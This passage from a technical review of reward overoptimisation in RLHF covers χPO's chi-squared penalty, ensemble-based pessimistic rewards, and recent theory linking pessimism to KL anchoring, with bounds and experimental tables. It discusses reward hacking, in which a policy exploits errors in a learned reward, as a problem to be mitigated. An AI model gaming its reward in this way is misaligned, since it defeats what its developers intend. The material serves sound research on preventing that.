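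The ratio also determines how much a reward error can grow when the policy changes. Let ε be the root-mean-square error of the estimated reward on responses from the reference policy, and let C be the average of π/π_ref over the responses of π, which equals 1 plus the chi-squared divergence. This C is an average, unlike the largest ratio used earlier. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality,

average error under π ≤ ε · √C.

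In the table, √C is 2.8 in the top row and 32 in the bottom row. If the learner pays a penalty of C/η, the amount by which an overestimate can exceed the penalty is at most

ε√C − C/η ≤ ηε²/4,

however far the policy moves. A KL penalty gives no such limit, because it can grow as slowly as the logarithm of C. For example, take a response that the reference gives 1 per cent of the time, with ε = 0.1 and η = 20. Its reward could be wrong by as much as 1.0. For a policy that always gives this response, the KL penalty is 0.23 and the chi-squared penalty is 5.

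### Chi-squared preference optimisation

The resulting method, χPO, changes one line of DPO. It replaces log z in DPO's loss with z + log z, where z = π(a)/π_ref(a). It also clips the difference between the two responses' terms to a fixed range.

χPO keeps the logarithm because a pure chi-squared penalty can set some probabilities to exactly zero, and the reward can then no longer be recovered from the policy. Its penalty is therefore half of Pearson's chi-squared (3.56 for the top row of the table) plus the KL divergence. For rewards between 0 and R, the optimal policy can make a response at most about 1 + ηR times as likely as the reference does, up to a constant. Under KL alone, the limit is exp(ηR). At η = 20 and R = 1, these limits are 21 and about 500 million.

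In the one-prompt example with n = 1,000 and the wrong reward column, the two penalties give the following results.

| η | Safe response, KL | True reward, KL | Safe response, χPO's penalty | True reward, χPO's penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 94% | 0.47 | 88% | 0.44 |
| 20 | 4% | 0.02 | 99% | 0.50 |
| 200 | 0% | 0.00 | 95% | 0.48 |

The KL policy does slightly better at η = 7, but χPO's penalty works over a much wider range of values. At η = 20, the KL policy also gives every response in the dataset a lower probability than the reference does, because nearly all the probability moves to a response that nobody compared. Huang and colleagues connect this to a known problem with DPO, which often lowers the probability of both preferred and rejected responses.

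The guarantee for χPO applies to plain reward. With high probability, its shortfall against any comparison policy is at most of order

√(CL/n) + C/η + ηL/n,

where C is the average ratio for the comparison policy and L is the logarithm of the number of candidate policies divided by the accepted failure probability. The second term is the cost of the penalty, and the third is the remaining overoptimisation. With the best η, which is proportional to √(Cn/L), the whole bound is of order √(CL/n). This is a single-policy guarantee at the usual 1/√n rate. It assumes that the candidate policies include the optimum of the penalised objective.

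The formula omits factors as large as exp(4R), which come from the Bradley-Terry model. When one response is far better than another, people almost always prefer it, so the size of the gap is hard to estimate from their comparisons. These factors don't grow with η, unlike those in the greedy-estimation proofs.

χPO still has to be tuned. The best η depends on C, which the user doesn't know. Setting η in proportion to √(n/L) avoids this, but the bound then grows with C instead of √C. Huang and colleagues say it is unclear how to find the best value from the data.

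The guarantee also requires preferences to follow the Bradley-Terry model. Huang and colleagues prove that covering the best policy is not enough for general preferences, which can be cyclic. They construct two problems that no algorithm can tell apart well enough to do well on both. However many comparisons an algorithm has, its duality gap is at least 1/8 on one of them.

### The summarisation experiment

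Huang and colleagues compared χPO with DPO on TL;DR, a dataset of human preferences between summaries. Both methods were fully offline. The reference policy was a fine-tuned Pythia model with a billion parameters. GPT-4o judged the summaries against a baseline. The table gives win rates in per cent, with standard errors over three runs.

| η | Passes through the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
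| 20 | 1 | 56.5 ± 1.3 | 55.8 ± 2.1 |
| 20 | 2 | 56.1 ± 0.6 | 50.3 ± 0.8 |
| 20 | 4 | 48.0 ± 1.6 | 38.0 ± 0.7 |
| 200 | 1 | 50.6 ± 1.6 | 14.7 ± 3.9 |
| 200 | 2 | 52.8 ± 2.3 | 3.4 ± 1.5 |
| 200 | 4 | 51.6 ± 0.8 | 0.5 ± 0.2 |

In the first row, which is the standard setting for DPO, the difference is within the noise. χPO's advantage appears with longer training or a weaker penalty, as the theory predicts. But χPO regularises more strongly than DPO at the same η, because it adds a chi-squared term to the KL term, and its policies did stay closer to the reference. The experiment shows that χPO is less sensitive to a bad setting, but not that it beats a well-tuned DPO. Huang and colleagues describe the experiment as preliminary.

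### Pessimistic rewards from ensembles

Developers can also make the reward itself pessimistic. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five reward models on the same comparisons. The models differed only in the starting values of the output layer and the order of the data. The researchers combined the five scores in three ways:

- the mean, which is not pessimistic;
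- the lowest score (worst-case optimisation);
- the mean minus λ times the variance of the scores (uncertainty-weighted optimisation).

Coste and colleagues followed Gao and colleagues' set-up, with a 1.4-billion-parameter policy, a 7-billion-parameter gold model and, in the main experiments, 44-million-parameter reward models. They also ran a version in which they reversed a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement between people.

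They first tested best-of-n sampling, which generates n responses and keeps the one with the highest score. With up to 12,500 samples per prompt, neither pessimistic rule overoptimised, but the mean did when labels were noisy. All three rules improved the final gold score over a single reward model, by about 30 per cent with clean labels and up to about 75 per cent with noisy ones. Since the mean also improved the score, part of the gain comes from averaging rather than pessimism.

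The PPO experiments compare pessimism and KL more directly. Without a KL penalty, the two pessimistic rules reduced overoptimisation but did not eliminate it. Adding a weak penalty (η = 100) prevented overoptimisation without notably lowering the gold score. With a single reward model, preventing it required a penalty 20 times as strong (η = 5), which lowered the gold score considerably. In this experiment the two safeguards worked best together, and pessimism allowed the policy to move further from the reference. PPO generated new responses, so the result doesn't show how pessimism would affect DPO.

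Running several large reward models takes a lot of compute. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) replaced three separate models with one network with three output layers, and the gold scores under PPO were similar.

### Pessimism and KL in work from 2025 and 2026

More recent work connects the strength of pessimism to that of the KL anchor. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, treat the reward of each response as a distribution and imagine an adversary that shifts it towards low values, at a KL cost. If the adversary's KL cost has the same weight as the policy's, 1/η, the effective reward is

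−(1/η) · log E[exp(−ηr)],

which equals μ − ησ²/2 when the distribution is normal with mean μ and variance σ². This is uncertainty-weighted optimisation with λ = η/2. A weaker anchor therefore comes with more pessimism. As η approaches zero, the formula gives the mean, and as η grows it approaches the lowest score.

For example, suppose eight of ten reward models give a response a score of 1 and the other two give it 0. The mean is 0.8 and the variance is 0.16.

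| η | Exact formula | μ − ησ²/2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| 10 | 0.16 | 0.00 |
| 50 | 0.03 | −3.20 |

At η = 50, the normal approximation is far below the lowest score from any model, so it is a poor substitute when the anchor is weak and the models' scores differ widely.

Hahami and colleagues present λ = η/2 as a default that leaves users one fewer setting to choose, but they equate the two weights for simplicity and note that a user could choose them separately. The default also relies on the variance reflecting real uncertainty, and a variance estimate from five models typically has a relative error of about 71 per cent. The paper is theoretical, so it doesn't establish how well the default works in training.

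*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) proposes a regulariser against reward hacking. It shows that, if the reward is linear in fixed features, the regulariser is equivalent to a form of pessimism that optimises the worst reward in a confidence region around the fitted reward.

*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) criticises KL penalties because training still maximises the same mistaken reward, only over a smaller set of policies. The paper recommends correcting the reward itself, and notes that some recent large-scale training of reasoning models has succeeded without a KL penalty.

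The success of training without a KL penalty is weak evidence about what happens with fixed preference data. One of the two cited examples used rule-based rewards, which aren't learned from comparisons and so lack the errors that cause overoptimisation in Gao and colleagues' experiments. Both examples also used online training. Dropping the penalty is riskier when the reward is estimated from a fixed dataset, unless something else, such as a pessimistic reward, accounts for the errors in that estimate.
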